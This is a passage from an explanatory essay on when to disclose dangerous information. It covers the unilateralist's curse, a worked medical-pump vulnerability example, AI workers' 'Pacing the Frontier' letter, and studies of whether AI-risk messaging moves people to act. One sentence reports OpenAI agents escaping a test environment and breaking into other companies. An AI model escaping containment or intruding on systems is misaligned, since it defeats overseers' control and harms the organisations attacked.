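Talking first may settle the disagreement without a vote, but asking others whether they know about a flaw may reveal it to them. Researchers who can't talk to each other can still allow for the curse by publishing only when the case seems unusually strong. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' models, estimates of the value of acting contain random errors with a standard deviation of 1. If only one person can act, they should go ahead if their estimate is above 0. If two people can act, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and if four can, about 1. Raising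 the threshold prevents some worthwhile disclosures, and each person has to guess how many others could act.

Another remedy is to follow an institution's rules. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until February 1975, when scientists at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. National laws can impose similar limits within a country, but the country that most favours an action may still go ahead with it.

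The historical record may not support this advice. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was, though most colleagues with access to the documents would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites Bostrom and colleagues' admission that history may not support their principle. Bostrom and colleagues respond that people may remember lone dissenters' successes better than their failures, and that the curse may have done some good by counteracting excessive deference to authority. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* adds that the curse is not a flaw in agents who allow for their own fallibility.

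Ellsberg's case is a better argument for letting people other than the holders vote than for consulting no one. Those with access to the papers worked for the government that the papers embarrassed. Bostrom and colleagues consider widening the vote to everyone affected, though a large vote would itself reveal many secrets. The researchers who know about the pump flaw could include in their vote a nurse and someone from a patients' group, who have no product or reputation to protect.

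### Warnings that create the capacity to act

The procedure so far treats capacity as fixed, but a warning can increase it. Suppose hospitals could take only half the pumps off the network when the notice arrived. On the earlier figures, telling them would do more harm than good. But hospitals might respond to the notice by sharing spare nurses, or the government might respond by paying for more. If that quickly raised the proportion of pumps they could disconnect to 70%, the total harm would be 46.5 instead of 67.5, and the warning would be worth giving.

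Attackers can also invest in response to the notice. With 70% of pumps off the network, the notice is worthwhile only if attacks stay below 2.75 times their original level. So the researcher has to predict which side will respond faster, and defenders usually do better if the notice gives them a way to coordinate, such as the phone number of a regulator with money to spend.

People who work on AI have tried to create capacity in this way. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they asked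 the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. They wanted to be able to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Willison (2026) later reported 1,324 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist.

Almost none of these employees could slow the industry alone, and a company that slowed down by itself might fall behind. They had little capacity to act on what they knew, by the procedure's first pass, but together they could ask for that capacity. OpenAI endorsed the effort and said it hoped to contribute to government-led work. The blogger thezvi argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that if nobody lays the groundwork in advance, it will be too late to coordinate well.

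The letter contained no dangerous method, so it gave attackers almost nothing. A rival government might have read it as a sign that automated AI development was close and spent more on its own program, the kind of investment the objection warns about. The signatures measure the employees' concern, not their capacity to act. The employees will have gained some capacity only if governments build tools that can slow down companies and countries that don't want to slow down.

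### Does concern about AI lead to action?

Members of the public have even less direct control over AI than employees of AI developers do, so they would have to act through petitions, votes or campaigns. Experiments suggest that worrying people is easier than getting them to take any of these actions.

In March 2026 Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued at a Harvard event that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people before and after. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from about 50% to about 70%. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs.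 There was no comparison group, the audience had chosen to come, and one of the researchers was the speaker. The survey measured only what people believed as they left.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that AI experts were only slightly more concerned after reading articles about safety, a difference too small to show that the articles had any effect. A warning probably changes fewer minds among people who already know the arguments.

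A larger experiment measured action, though its messages concerned jobs rather than catastrophe. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 and showed some of them a made-up politician's statement about AI and automation. A pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, from 64%. It had no clear effect on willingness to sign a petition, while optimistic and balanced statements reduced that willingness by about three points.

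Almost 43% of the people in Battiston and colleagues' experiment said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did. The petition link came at the end of the survey, which probably put some people off. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no remaining effect on policy preferences. One message can apparently change people's stated preferences without giving them a lasting reason to act.

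Which danger people are told about seems to matter too. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder, describes a randomised trial that Social Change Lab, a British research organisation, ran in March 2026. In the trial, 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI, and researchers measured their willingness to act. On the trial's index, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58 and human extinction 14. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, so low turnout in one experiment doesn't mean people never act.

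The essay takes some possible reasons from *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), by Trippenbach and colleagues. People avoid thinking about their own deaths and find rapid, accelerating change hard to imagine. A story in which everybody dies also leaves nobody to rescue and nothing for the listener to do. The researchers recommend campaigning on everyday harms, so they have a stake in this explanation, but it fits the fear-appeal experiments, in which frightening messages worked better when they told people how to protect themselves.

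Another explanation has less to do with wording. The essay contrasts a London protest about extinction, which drew about 300 people, with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town that collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. A town can often refuse permission for a building, though not for a new AI model, so the residents had a decision to influence and somebody nearby to pressure. If that made the difference, a campaign about extinction needs an institution able to act on it at least as much as it needs a better slogan.

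Stronger messages about everyday harms would also carry a risk. People who campaign against data centres may win quieter towns and lower electricity bills without making AI any less dangerous. The essay itself says its least proven claim is that such campaigns overlap with rules for the most advanced models.

People may support precautions against catastrophe without believing in it. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) found in its first round that American respondents supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Liberals found warnings attributed to Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Someone choosing whom to tell should therefore also consider who should tell them.

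### Who judges what people can do?

The researcher who found the pump flaw may understand the software well but not know how many nurses a hospital can spare. The maker knows the hospitals better, but it would lose sales if they heard about the flaw, so it has a reason to say that they couldn't cope with the news. The hospitals are the best judges of their own staffing. A regulator could ask them, without naming the model or the flaw, whether they could run their pumps off the network for two months, as if it were planning an exercise.

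Suppose the researcher thinks that hospitals are equally likely to take 80% or 30% of the pumps off the network. If she tells them immediately, the total harm will be 36 in the first case and 88.5 in the second. The average is 62.25, slightly worse than the 60 from telling only the maker. If the regulator spends five days asking first, the harm during those days is 5. She then tells the hospitals in the first case, for a total of 38, but not in the second, for a total of 60. The average is 49, so asking is well worth the delay, provided that it doesn't alert attackers.

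Even in the second case, the regulator could tell only the hospitals that said they could act. This would reduce the harm as long as leaks from that smaller group raised attacks by less than about a third.

Asking first is valuable here because nobody can recall a notice after thousands of people have read it. Silence can also do permanent damage, since a patient could die from a tampered dose during the five days. Because publication is irreversible, a short delay to find something out is justified, but irreversibility is a much weaker reason to keep the information secret indefinitely.

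People who keep a secret also tend to get used to it, especially if it protects them from blame. The researcher could guard against this by recording on the first day why she is waiting and what would change her mind. A hospital safety body, or someone else who gains nothing from the secrecy, could then check after 30 days whether more hospitals can now act and whether the maker is still on schedule.
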